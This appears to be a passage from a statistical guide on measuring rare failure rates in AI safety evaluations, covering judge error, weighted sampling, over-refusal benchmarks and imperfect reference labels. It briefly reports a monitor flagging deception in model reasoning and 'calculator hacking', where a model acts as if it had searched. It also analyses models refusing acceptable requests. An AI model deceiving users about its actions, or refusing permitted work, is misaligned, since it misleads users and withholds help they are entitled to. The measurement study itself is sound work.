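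If a judge makes no false flags on n acceptable responses, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, an evaluator would need about 30,000 acceptable responses, similar to those in ordinary use, with no false flags.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false flags, as long as sensitivity stays above a minimum.

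Experts could instead label a random sample and ignore the judge, but they would find few violations. At a true rate of 0.14%, a sample of 5,400 responses would contain seven or eight. If they found eight, the 95% interval would run from 0.06% to 0.29%.

### Reviewing the flags and the rest

A two-stage design makes better use of the same 5,400 expert labels. A cheap classifier first screens every conversation. Experts then review one random sample of the conversations it flagged and another of those it passed. The evaluator scales the number of violations found in each sample up to the size of its group and adds the two.

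| | Conversations | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 240 | 1,200 | 1,110 to 1,290 |
| Unflagged | 998,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 200 | 5 to 1,100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,400 | 241 | 1,400 | |

The estimated rate is 0.14%. The evaluator does not need to know the classifier's false-positive rate, because the experts identify its false flags directly. About 800 of the 2,000 flags are false, a false-positive rate of 0.08%. Measuring that rate on 5,000 acceptable conversations would produce about four false flags and an interval from 0.02% to 0.2%. At the upper end of that interval, all 2,000 flags could be false.

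Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations, where the one violation found stands for 200. The true total could plausibly be between 1,200 and 2,300, so the classifier might have caught nearly all the violations or only about half. Reviewing more flagged conversations would barely narrow that range. To lower the upper limit on missed violations to about 100, the experts would have to review 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no violations. The one violation they found is also worth rechecking, since a mistaken label there would change the total by 200.

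Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes a method similar to reviewing flagged conversations. Meta uses the number of removals and their measured precision to estimate how many Facebook and Instagram posts it removed by mistake. It makes a separate estimate for each type of harm, because it removes hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million spam posts with 95% precision and 8 million violent posts with 80% precision. The combined precision would be 94.6%, which would imply about 0.4 million wrongful removals of violent posts instead of the actual 1.6 million. An AI developer would make the same mistake by pooling its flags across policies.

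### Sampling by classifier score

Many classifiers give each conversation a score instead of a yes or no, which lets the evaluator review a larger share of the doubtful ones. In the next table, the evaluator has split the unflagged conversations into a middle-scoring group and a low-scoring group, and divided the same 5,400 reviews among these two groups and the flagged conversations.

| Score | Conversations | Reviewed | Violations found | Each one counts as | Estimated violations |
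|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 400 | 240 | 5 | 1,200 |
| Middle | 18,000 | 1,500 | 15 | 12 | 180 |
| Low | 980,000 | 3,500 | 0 | 280 | 0 |

Each violation that experts find counts as one divided by its conversation's chance of being reviewed. This keeps the estimate unbiased even though experts review high-scoring conversations far more often. If the low-scoring group contains about 20 violations, the typical error of the total falls from about 200 to about 100.

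The evaluator cannot prove that improvement from the sample alone. Even if reviewers find no violations in 3,500 low-scoring conversations, there could still be about 840 among the 980,000. A good score lowers the expected error, but only reviewing more low-scoring conversations can rule out a large number of missed violations.

Pinterest uses a continuous version of this design. It measures the share of views that go to content breaking a policy, so an image that a million people saw counts for more than one that ten people saw. Each day it samples images with a probability proportional to

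views × (risk score + a small constant).

The small constant gives even images with very low scores some chance of selection. Images without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median. A language model then labels the sampled images, and the estimate divides each image's contribution by its chance of selection. The risk score is used only for sampling, not as a label.

Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year. Sampling by risk score as well as views, rather than by views alone, increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4 across three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% in the measured rate. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check their accuracy.

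Sampling can favour risky content too strongly. In a simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of 0.5%, sampling by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This happens because low-scoring images then have almost no chance of selection, so the few that are sampled receive very large weights.

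A classifier that gets worse over time also widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. When the researchers weakened the score in the simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the interval grew by 27% and then by 63%.

### The labeller's errors remain

Reweighting corrects for the uneven sampling but not for the labeller's mistakes. Pinterest's estimate approaches the share of views that the language model would flag, rightly or wrongly, if it labelled everything. The two-stage example avoids this problem only because experts supplied the labels.

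Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. At a measured rate of 0.1%, the first threshold is a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and checking that directly would take about 30,000 acceptable images. But when violations are rare, exceeding this threshold is nearly the same as having more than one false flag in ten, so reviewing a few hundred flags, weighted like the rest of the sample, would usually be enough to check it.

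Pinterest sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers to measure the labeling error rates on the same mix of content as the estimate. Before trusting a sudden rise in the estimate, the team reruns the labels, and experts review the images that contributed most to the rise. The false flags they find are usually borderline cases, not harmless content.

### Reusing labels across experiments

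Labelling a new sample for every product experiment would be expensive. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe how Pinterest reuses the labels from its daily samples. It divides images into buckets by classifier score and estimates the share of each bucket that belongs to a category. For each experiment, it then needs only the share of views in each bucket:

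estimated rate = sum over buckets of (share of views in the bucket × category's share of the bucket).

Suppose 0.1% of views fall in a high-score bucket where 60% are violations, 0.9% fall in a middle bucket where 2% are violations, and 99% fall in a low bucket where 0.005% are violations. The estimated violation rate is 0.06% + 0.018% + 0.005%, or 0.083%. If an experiment halves the views in the high bucket, the estimate falls to 0.053% without any new labels.

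The system covers about 100 experiments a day. In roughly 300 checks against fresh language-model labels, its 95% interval contained the language-model estimate 92% of the time. Most published examples concern categories that make up 1% to 4% of views, so they are weak evidence for much rarer violations.

In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out images with high scores for two categories, and the bucket method overstated the effect on both.

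| | Fall according to new labels | Fall according to score buckets |
|---|---|---|
| First category | 0.70 points | 1.03 points |
| Second category | 0.31 points | 0.49 points |

Xu and colleagues describe the effects as agreeing in sign and magnitude, but the bucket figures are about 50% larger. They also write that every bucket estimate fell within the interval from the new labels, but one estimate, 0.87%, fell below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. The gaps could be due to chance, or the images that replaced the filtered ones may have belonged to the categories more often than their scores suggested.

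The method assumes that responses with the same score are equally likely to be violations in every experiment. An earlier section's estimator, which counted each flag as a fraction of a violation, made a similar assumption and failed when the true rate changed. If a new AI model broke a policy in one more response per thousand in a way that the classifier scored low, the true rate in the example would more than double, to about 0.18%, but the bucket estimate would stay at 0.083%. A developer who reuses buckets across models therefore needs fresh reviews of low-scoring responses from each model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in language-model labels also affect both the buckets and the checks.

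### OpenAI's deception monitor

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning was run on conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking. On a separate internal dataset, the monitor had 81% precision and 84% sensitivity.

Multiplying the reported rates by precision and dividing by sensitivity gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5. The correction is small because precision and sensitivity are nearly equal, but it assumes that the monitor was equally precise on both models. If its sensitivity and false-positive rate were the same on both, its precision would be lower on the model that deceives less. In that case, if the 81% precision is right for o3, the false-positive rate would be about 0.96%, the corrected rate for GPT-5 would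 be 1.4%, and only 55% of the flags on GPT-5 would be right. Deception would then be 70% lower in GPT-5 than in o3, compared with 56% lower in the reported rates.

The monitor's precision may not apply to either model, because OpenAI measured it on an internal dataset and does not say what share of those conversations were deceptive. If half were, the published figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%, nearly ten times the share of GPT-5 responses that the monitor flagged. The dataset's error rates could hold in real use only if fewer than about a tenth of its conversations were deceptive. Reviewing 400 flagged responses from each model would measure the monitor's precision on that model to within about five points. Estimating how much deception the monitor missed would require reviewing a sample of unflagged responses.

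### Four decimal places

The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. OpenAI made this estimate by replaying recent GPT-5.2 conversations with the new model and labelling the responses automatically.

If the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 acceptable responses, removing those false flags would raise the figure to about 99.963%. If it instead missed half of the violations, the corrected figure would be 99.907%. OpenAI would need to know the grader's false-positive rate to about one in a million for the fourth decimal place to be meaningful. Establishing that would take around three million acceptable responses, even if the grader flagged none of them.

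Even with a perfect grader, sampling error would make the last digits of the system card's estimate unreliable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to study the replay method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. If the system card's estimate came from a sample of that size, it would be based on about 93 flags, and the 95% interval would run from 99.944% to 99.963%.

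Williams and colleagues also checked the forecasts against about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations after release. Their graders marked 63.4 turns per 100,000 as harassment, about a third more than the system card's estimate. A revised forecast, which they fixed before looking at the outcomes, was further off, at 36.5. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0 would have been more accurate than either forecast. In the system card, OpenAI had expected the live rate to be lower than its estimate because the product has other safeguards besides the model.

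The replay forecast beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations helped them separate that cause from changes in what users asked.

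These comparisons test the replay, not the grader, because GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed and the live responses and its false flags would appear in both. The live harassment rate on the original GPT-5 was 32.0 per 100,000, so if the grader errs equally often on every model, its false-positive rate is at most about 0.032%. Up to half of the GPT-5.4 flags could then be false, which would leave three to six correctly flagged violations per 10,000 turns, plus any the grader missed.

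Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI described its GPT-5.5 harassment estimate of 0.056% more cautiously. It called the flagged turns "potentially violating" and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. That wording suits a reported rate better than a claim about actual violations.

### Failures too rare for the sample

It is hard to estimate how often a rare failure happens from a single case. One case in the 100,000 conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled is consistent with rates from about 0.00003% to 0.006%.

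When Williams and colleagues searched for unknown kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. This limits the search to behaviours with a rate above roughly 0.003%. The evidence for the assumption is thin, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, that the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

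For rarer failures, they suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, as Pinterest does. OpenAI has also described a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. Such a tool can find examples on its own, but the evaluator needs to know each conversation's chance of selection to estimate a rate from them. Neither approach finds failures that only a new feature can cause if no earlier conversation used it.

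### Signs of distress among users

Some of the rarest published rates describe users instead of model responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates for ChatGPT.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

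For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI calls the estimates initial and says they may change materially. In a footnote, it compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The psychosis figure is also one in 10,000, or 0.01% of messages, so a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce that figure even if no user were in distress. OpenAI does not say whether it removed expected false flags from the estimates, or how many cases the detector missed.

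Counting users instead of messages can magnify the effect of false positives, as repeated attempts did in the jailbreak tests. Suppose a user sends 20 messages a week and is counted if any of them is flagged. With a false-positive rate of 0.005% per message and independent errors, the detector would wrongly count 0.1% of such users, more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania. The detector must therefore make fewer errors, its errors must be concentrated among fewer users, or OpenAI must use a stricter rule for counting users.

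OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether a model's response was desirable. They were not judging whether users were in distress, so the agreement rate is relevant to the company's claims that its new model responds better, but not to the prevalence estimates in the table.

Clinicians could check those estimates with the two-stage design, by reading samples of flagged and unflagged messages. Finding out how many flags were false would take modest effort, but finding missed cases would be much harder. If the detector missed one message in 10,000, the same rate it reports for psychosis and mania, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 unflagged messages to find one missed case.

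## How do rater errors distort over-refusal rates?

The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that a model refuses, so it depends on two labels. Someone labels each request as acceptable or not, usually once, while building the test set. A rater then labels each response as a refusal or not. Both kinds of label contain mistakes, and better refusal raters cannot fix mistakes in the request labels.

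*ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) defines an over-refusal as a model refusing a benign request for safety reasons. Refusals for other reasons, such as being unable to open an attachment, don't count. In practice, the researchers asked people only whether the request was benign and whether the model refused it. They assumed that safety-trained models refuse benign requests mostly out of caution. All 20 volunteers accepted the definition, but they agreed with each other only moderately when applying it (Fleiss' kappa = 0.552).

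### Harmful requests in the "acceptable" set

Suppose raters label 1,000 requests acceptable, but 30 of them (3%) are harmful. A model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of acceptable ones. It will refuse about 28.5 of the 30 harmful requests and 19.4 of the other 970, so the reported over-refusal rate is 4.8% instead of the true 2%. Nearly 60% of the refusals counted as over-refusals are correct.

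The same mistake makes the safer of two models look more overcautious. A second model that refuses the same 2% of acceptable requests but only 60% of harmful ones would have a lower reported over-refusal rate, 3.7%, only because it helps with more harmful requests.

An evaluator who knows the share of harmful requests can subtract their effect:

corrected rate = (reported rate − harmful share × refusal rate on harmful requests) / (1 − harmful share).

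This gives 2% in the example, but it would give 2.9% if the evaluator estimated the harmful share at 2%, and 1.0% if they estimated it at 4%. Reading the 48 refused requests and removing the harmful ones is safer.

Large over-refusal test sets are likely to contain some harmful prompts because of how they are built. To build *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as milder ones that other models might still refuse. Three models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. Compared with expert labels, the vote passed 16% of harmful prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. Cui and colleagues believe the starting share was lower than 10%.

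At a share of 1.8%, the benchmark's 80,000 prompts could include about 1,450 harmful ones. Cui and colleagues also published a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones, so selecting refused prompts raises the share that are mislabelled. If a third of the 1,450 ended up in the subset, they would make up almost half of it.

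Zhang and colleagues had volunteers read a random sample of the hard subset, and by majority vote the volunteers judged about 51% of the prompts harmful. The volunteers also rated prompts from *XSTest* (2023), a set of 250 hand-written safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. On average, 17% of the volunteers considered an XSTest prompt harmful, compared with 53% for a prompt in the hard subset, counting "not sure" as half a vote.

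The volunteers' labels are also imperfect. They split almost evenly on about a third of the hard prompts, including one about making a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. Nearly all of them objected to a question about expressing controversial opinions online without detection, although a dissident might have good reason to ask it. Cui and colleagues also tried human workers but found them less accurate than the models because many prompts need specialist knowledge. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes disagreements about XSTest's labels to ambiguous prompts and overly strict judges, not to systematic mislabelling. That explanation is plausible for a small hand-written set, but less convincing for prompts chosen because models refused them.

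The volunteers' prompt labels change the results greatly. In the next table, the first column gives the average share of volunteers who saw a refusal in the model's responses to the hard prompts, which approximates the over-refusal rate under the benchmark's own labels. The second column gives Zhang and colleagues' published rate. They removed refusals of harmful prompts from the count but still divided by all the prompts, so the third column divides by only the roughly 49% of prompts that the volunteers considered acceptable.

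| Model | Refusals seen, all prompts | Over-refusals as a share of all prompts | Over-refusals as a share of acceptable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 76% | 32% | about 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 13% | about 27% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 41% | 14% | about 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 5% | about 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 1% | about 2% |

Llama refused far more prompts than Phi, but most of its extra refusals were of prompts that the volunteers thought it should refuse. When the harmful prompts are excluded, the two models have similar over-refusal rates.

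### Checking refusal labels against people

The second label, whether the response is a refusal, seems easier to assign because refusals often open with an apology. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to detect refusals: lists of common refusal phrases, classifiers trained on refusals, and general language models used as judges.

Phrase lists miss refusals that use other words. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared three methods with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The human labels marked 94 responses as refusals. A list of 31 phrases found only 53 of them and wrongly flagged 4 other responses, which gives a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of 47%. A judge trained for the task found 87 and wrongly flagged 13, which gives 50%.

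A list of refusal phrases can still work for a model that refuses in a consistent way. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 of 91 refusals by one Qwen model on a set of harmful prompts began with the same four words.

Language-model judges and trained classifiers tend to make the opposite mistake, labelling some non-refusals as refusals. Howard and colleagues used the majority label from a panel of three safety classifiers. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 50 responses without seeing the panel's labels. They had deliberately chosen 25 responses that the panel called refusals and 25 that it did not. The human majority disagreed with 5 of the 25 refusal labels and none of the others. The refusal rate in this sample was therefore 50% by the panel's labels and 40% by the human labels, but the 50% only reflects how the researchers chose the sample.

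The human annotators split two to one on all of the panel's five errors. Two of the errors involved fictional subjects, such as the medical records of Sherlock Holmes. For these, the annotators' instructions said that telling the user a request is impossible does not count as a refusal. The best of the three classifiers, WildGuard, matched the human majority on 48 responses, while the panel's vote matched it on 45.

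*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) tested WildGuard on responses to all 450 XSTest prompts, 200 of which are unsafe. Three of the researchers labelled each response, and all three agreed on 401. WildGuard matched 96.3% of those unanimous labels but only 89.5% of the majority labels on the full set. This implies that it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 disputed responses, which is worse than guessing. Joad and colleagues regard these as ambiguous cases, not systematic errors, but the distinction matters little for a refusal rate. If WildGuard labelled every disputed response it got wrong as a refusal, those errors would raise its measured refusal rate on this set by about 7 points.

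Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, labelled 100 responses by hand and compared the labels with those of two language-model judges. The judges agreed with each other on 89 responses, and 8 of those 89 shared labels were wrong. In 7 of the 8, the judges labelled the response a refusal and Jordan labelled it an answer. The refusal rate among the 89 was 74% by the judges' labels and 67% by Jordan's.

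The fourth check found a much larger problem. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions about life in the Middle East and North Africa, to be answered on a numerical scale. They used a small language model to label refusals. Three annotators then read 500 of the responses labelled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27%) contained a real answer. Typically, the tested model said it had no data or no personal opinions, then gave a number anyway.

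Zahraei and colleagues checked all 218,901 refusal labels for the same mistake, using a rule-based screen that had agreed well with the annotators. The screen marked 36.5% of the labels as probably wrong. Their main measure is the gap between a model's refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions. Relabelling reduced the average gap only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but the correction was concentrated in two models that tend to write long, hedged answers. FANAR-1.9B's gap fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points and Aya-Expanse-8B's from 27.3 to 11.6. Because the judge made more errors on some models than on others, FANAR-1.9B had looked extremely cautious when it was mostly long-winded.

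### How far the checks generalise

All four checks found too many refusal labels, but each check's error rate applies only to the responses it covered. In Howard and colleagues' check of 50 responses, for example, 5 of the panel's 25 refusal labels were wrong. If the panel reported an over-refusal rate of 5% on other responses, correcting for that error would give 4%. But with so few responses checked, the true share of wrong refusal labels could be anywhere from 9% to 39%, and the panel could also have missed refusals in up to about 11% of the responses it passed, so the true over-refusal rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 15%.

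The choice of responses to check also affects the direction of the errors found. Zahraei and colleagues' annotators read only responses labelled as refusals, so they could not have found a missed refusal. Jordan deliberately oversampled responses that judges were likely to get wrong. In that sample, about 11% of the 66 refusal verdicts and 4% of the 23 non-refusal verdicts were wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. In three of the four checks, researchers labelled responses from their own studies. The first three checks also mixed harmful requests with acceptable ones, although only responses to acceptable requests count toward over-refusal.

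The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) did better, matching the agreed human label on 95 of 100 responses. But even a 5% error rate is large when measuring an over-refusal rate of 2%. XSTest's human annotators disagreed on between 1.6% and 6.2% of responses, depending on the model.

Errors in judging requests and errors in judging refusals also add up. In the earlier example, the model refused about 48 of 1,000 supposedly acceptable requests. Suppose the refusal judge correctly flags all of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 952 responses, or 19 more. The reported over-refusal rate is then 6.7%, over three times the true 2%, and only 29% of the flags are refusals of acceptable requests. An expert could find that share by reading the 67 flagged exchanges and checking whether each request was acceptable and whether the model refused it.

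### Answers that partly refuse

Most of the disputed responses in these checks fall between a refusal and an answer. A model may answer only half of a harmless request, offer general principles instead of details, or call the request dangerous and then fulfil it. Zahraei and colleagues call refusal "a graded phenomenon" that a two-way label reduces to yes or no.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 acceptable requests, refuses 20 outright, gives a hedged or incomplete response to 60 and answers the other 920. Even if the raters make no mistakes, its over-refusal rate is 2% if they count those 60 responses as answers and 8% if they count them as refusals.

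A two-way label therefore needs a rule for responses that are neither clear compliance nor clear refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tells annotators to choose "compliance" if a response contains substantial content that directly resolves the request, and "refusal" for everything else, including nonsense. Six annotators agreed closely when applying this rule, with an average kappa of about 0.9. The benchmark measures responses to unsafe requests, where nonsense does no harm. On acceptable requests, the same rule would count a garbled answer from a weak model as over-refusal.

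XSTest uses three labels instead: full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A response that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time is a partial refusal. Separate counts show that the model in the example fully refused 2% of requests and partially refused 6%, and readers can combine the figures as they see fit.

A third label, however, creates two new boundaries that are also hard to judge, and researchers draw them in different places. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "partial refusal" as a response that fulfils the request but adds a disclaimer or ethical remarks. Jordan counts an answer with disclaimers as full compliance and labels a response "partial" when it withholds the core of the request. A partial-refusal rate of 6% could therefore mean that a model adds disclaimers or ethical remarks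 to 6% of its responses, or that it withholds the core of the request in 6% of them.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the judge written rulings for difficult cases. A disclaimer followed by the requested content counts as compliance, while a response to a harmful request that stays on topic but leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal. If the user forgets to include a text they want classified and the model asks for it, the response counts as "ambiguous". Jordan has a separate label for such clarifying questions. Without one, a strict rater could count a sensible question as over-refusal, as WildGuard did when a model asked what kind of food a friend liked before recommending a restaurant.

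### The same strictness moves both rates

Evaluators often use the same refusal judge for acceptable and harmful requests, and count every harmful request that the model did not refuse as a violation. If the judge counts hedged responses as refusals, the measured over-refusal rate rises and the measured violation rate falls.

Suppose the model in the example also receives 1,000 harmful requests. It refuses 850, hedges on 100 and fully complies with 50. An expert reads the hedged responses and finds that 40 of the 100 responses to harmful requests contain harmful help, and 45 of the 60 responses to acceptable requests gave the user what they needed.

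| Treatment of hedged responses | Over-refusal rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All count as refusals | 8% | 5% |
| All count as answers | 2% | 15% |
| Each is judged by its content | 3.5% | 9% |

A panel that reads hedging as refusal makes the model look safer and more cautious than it is, while a lenient panel makes it look more helpful and more dangerous. A developer who changed panels between two releases could report that the model had become safer but less helpful, even if both releases gave the same responses.

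Errors in refusal labels affect the violation rate less if a rater judges harm separately. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses WildGuard for both the refusal and harm labels, and notes that a response that does not refuse has not necessarily complied. Its harm label is also biased, because it includes responses that only begin to comply or repeat the request.

Strict judges understate compliance in practice. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a judge could label a response as complied, refused or deflected, and only "complied" counted as an answer. Two people who relabelled 300 responses agreed with the judge almost exactly on refusals but labelled many of the "deflected" responses as complied. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts a hedged response to a harmful request as compliance only if the general principles it gives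 are concrete enough to advance the request. This rule is sensible, but it makes the violation rate depend on how a judge interprets "concrete enough".

The judge can also refuse to grade. In SomaliBench, the judge's own safety system declined 34 of 800 cases, and a Somali-speaking author labelled them by hand. Recording those cases as refusals by the model under test could have made some models' violation rates too low.

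Differences between rates measured with the same judge are usually less sensitive to the judge's strictness than the rates themselves. Jordan's study tested whether a model becomes more willing to grant a small request after refusing a larger one, and recalculated the effect under five rules for combining the judges' labels. For eight of nine models, the effect changed by at most 2.5 points and kept its direction. For Gemini 3 Flash, where the effect was close to zero and the judges disagreed most, the most lenient rule reversed it.

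Comparisons across models are less protected from rater errors, because some models hedge more than others. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how many harmful prompts they rejected and by how many of the hard "safe" prompts they rejected, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings. They interpret this as a trade-off in which most models become safer by over-refusing. A strict judge would produce some of the same pattern, since it raises both rejection rates for models that hedge a lot. Mislabelled prompts would also produce some of it. If half of the hard subset is harmful, a model that rejects 95% of harmful prompts will appear to over-refuse at least 47% of the subset, and a model that rejects 40% will appear to over-refuse at least 20%, even if neither ever refuses an acceptable request.

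The trade-off is probably not just an artefact, because Zhang and colleagues' volunteers also saw models refuse many prompts that the volunteers considered acceptable. Measuring how much of the correlation is real would require relabelling the hard subset, dropping the harmful prompts and judging the hedged responses by their content.

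## What if the reference labels are wrong too?

Every correction in the earlier sections assumes the reference labels are correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, where they suppose that human reviewers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol.

Suppose 5% of a model's responses are violations, and the reviewers who supply the reference labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. They will report a violation rate of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.4%. Suppose also that the judge under test is perfect. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 responses.

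| | Reviewers: violation | Reviewers: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Judge passed | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The judge flagged exactly the 50 violations. Measured against the reviewers, though, its sensitivity is 45/64, or 0.70, because the reviewers wrongly flagged 19 acceptable responses. Its apparent false-positive rate is 5/936, or 0.5%, because the reviewers missed five violations that it caught. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives

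(0.05 − 0.0053) / (0.703 − 0.0053) = 0.064.

The correction turns an accurate 5% into 6.4%. Prediction-powered inference gives the same answer, because it adds the mean gap of 1.4 points between the reviewers' labels and the judge's. Both methods estimate the rate that the reviewers would report if they labelled everything.

The problem grows as violations become rarer. At a true rate of 1%, the same reviewers would report 2.9%, and the perfect judge would appear to catch only 31% of violations. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives a general formula for a judge whose mistakes are independent of the reviewers':

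apparent sensitivity = true sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × reviewers' false-positive rate × J / reviewers' reported rate.

The loss in measured sensitivity is proportional to the judge's J, so it is larger for better judges. At a true violation rate of 5%, the perfect judge's measured sensitivity falls by 30 percentage points, and the constructed rater's falls by 24, from 0.85 to 0.61.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) describes a "tendency to wrongly agree", in which a test is more likely to repeat the reference's mistake than to avoid it. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the reviewers would appear to have no errors. An evaluator who chose the judge that agreed most often with the reviewers would prefer it to one that made no mistakes.

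### Improving the labels

The simplest remedy is to collect several reference labels for each response. If three such reviewers err independently, their majority label has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 0.12%, so the estimated violation rate is 5.0%. But if all three wrongly flag the same 2% of acceptable responses, such as faithful translations of hateful text, the majority label is wrong on all of those too. It also misses fewer violations than one reviewer does, so the estimate rises to 6.8%, which is further from the true rate than one reviewer's 6.4%.

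Another remedy is to have a more senior expert adjudicate the cases on which reviewers disagree. With two independent reviewers and a perfect adjudicator, the reported rate would be 5.0%, and the adjudicator would read only about 46 of the 1,000 responses. But the adjudicator never sees responses that both reviewers mislabelled, so the evaluator should also have the adjudicator check a random sample of the responses on which the reviewers agreed. Most of the reference labels at MLCommons came from a single reviewer, so those labels had no disagreements to adjudicate.

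Extra reviewers do not help if they misunderstand the task in the same way. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. The task was to judge only the chatbot's response, but some raters judged the whole conversation and flagged safe responses because the user had said something harmful. Clearer instructions would fix this.

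### Treating the reviewers as fallible

An evaluator can also treat reviewers as one more rater with measurable error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to the reviewers. In the example, this gives a violation rate of (0.064 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 5%. If the judge and the reviewers err independently, a similar calculation recovers the judge's real error rates.

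The correction requires a set of responses with adjudicated labels, which the evaluator uses to estimate the reviewers' error rates. With 400 acceptable responses in that set, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of at least 1.5 percentage points, however many other responses the reviewers labelled. The method also assumes that the adjudicators are right. Choi and colleagues note that if each response has one label and nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, the data generally cannot determine the true rate.

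A latent-class model such as Dawid-Skene can include the reviewers as ordinary raters and needs no adjudicated labels, but it assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) weakens that assumption. The method needs at least three imperfect raters and allows their errors to vary with recorded features of the text, such as its length or a numerical summary of its meaning. Raters may then share mistakes on difficult texts, provided that the features capture the difficulty. With more than three raters, the evaluator can partly test this weaker assumption.

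The features may not be enough when a response misleads most raters. In the earlier example, raters flagged 85% of violations and 80% of the misleading acceptable responses. Even if the features identified exactly the texts that look like violations, the raters' J within that group would be only 0.05, so their labels would be little help in telling which texts were violations.

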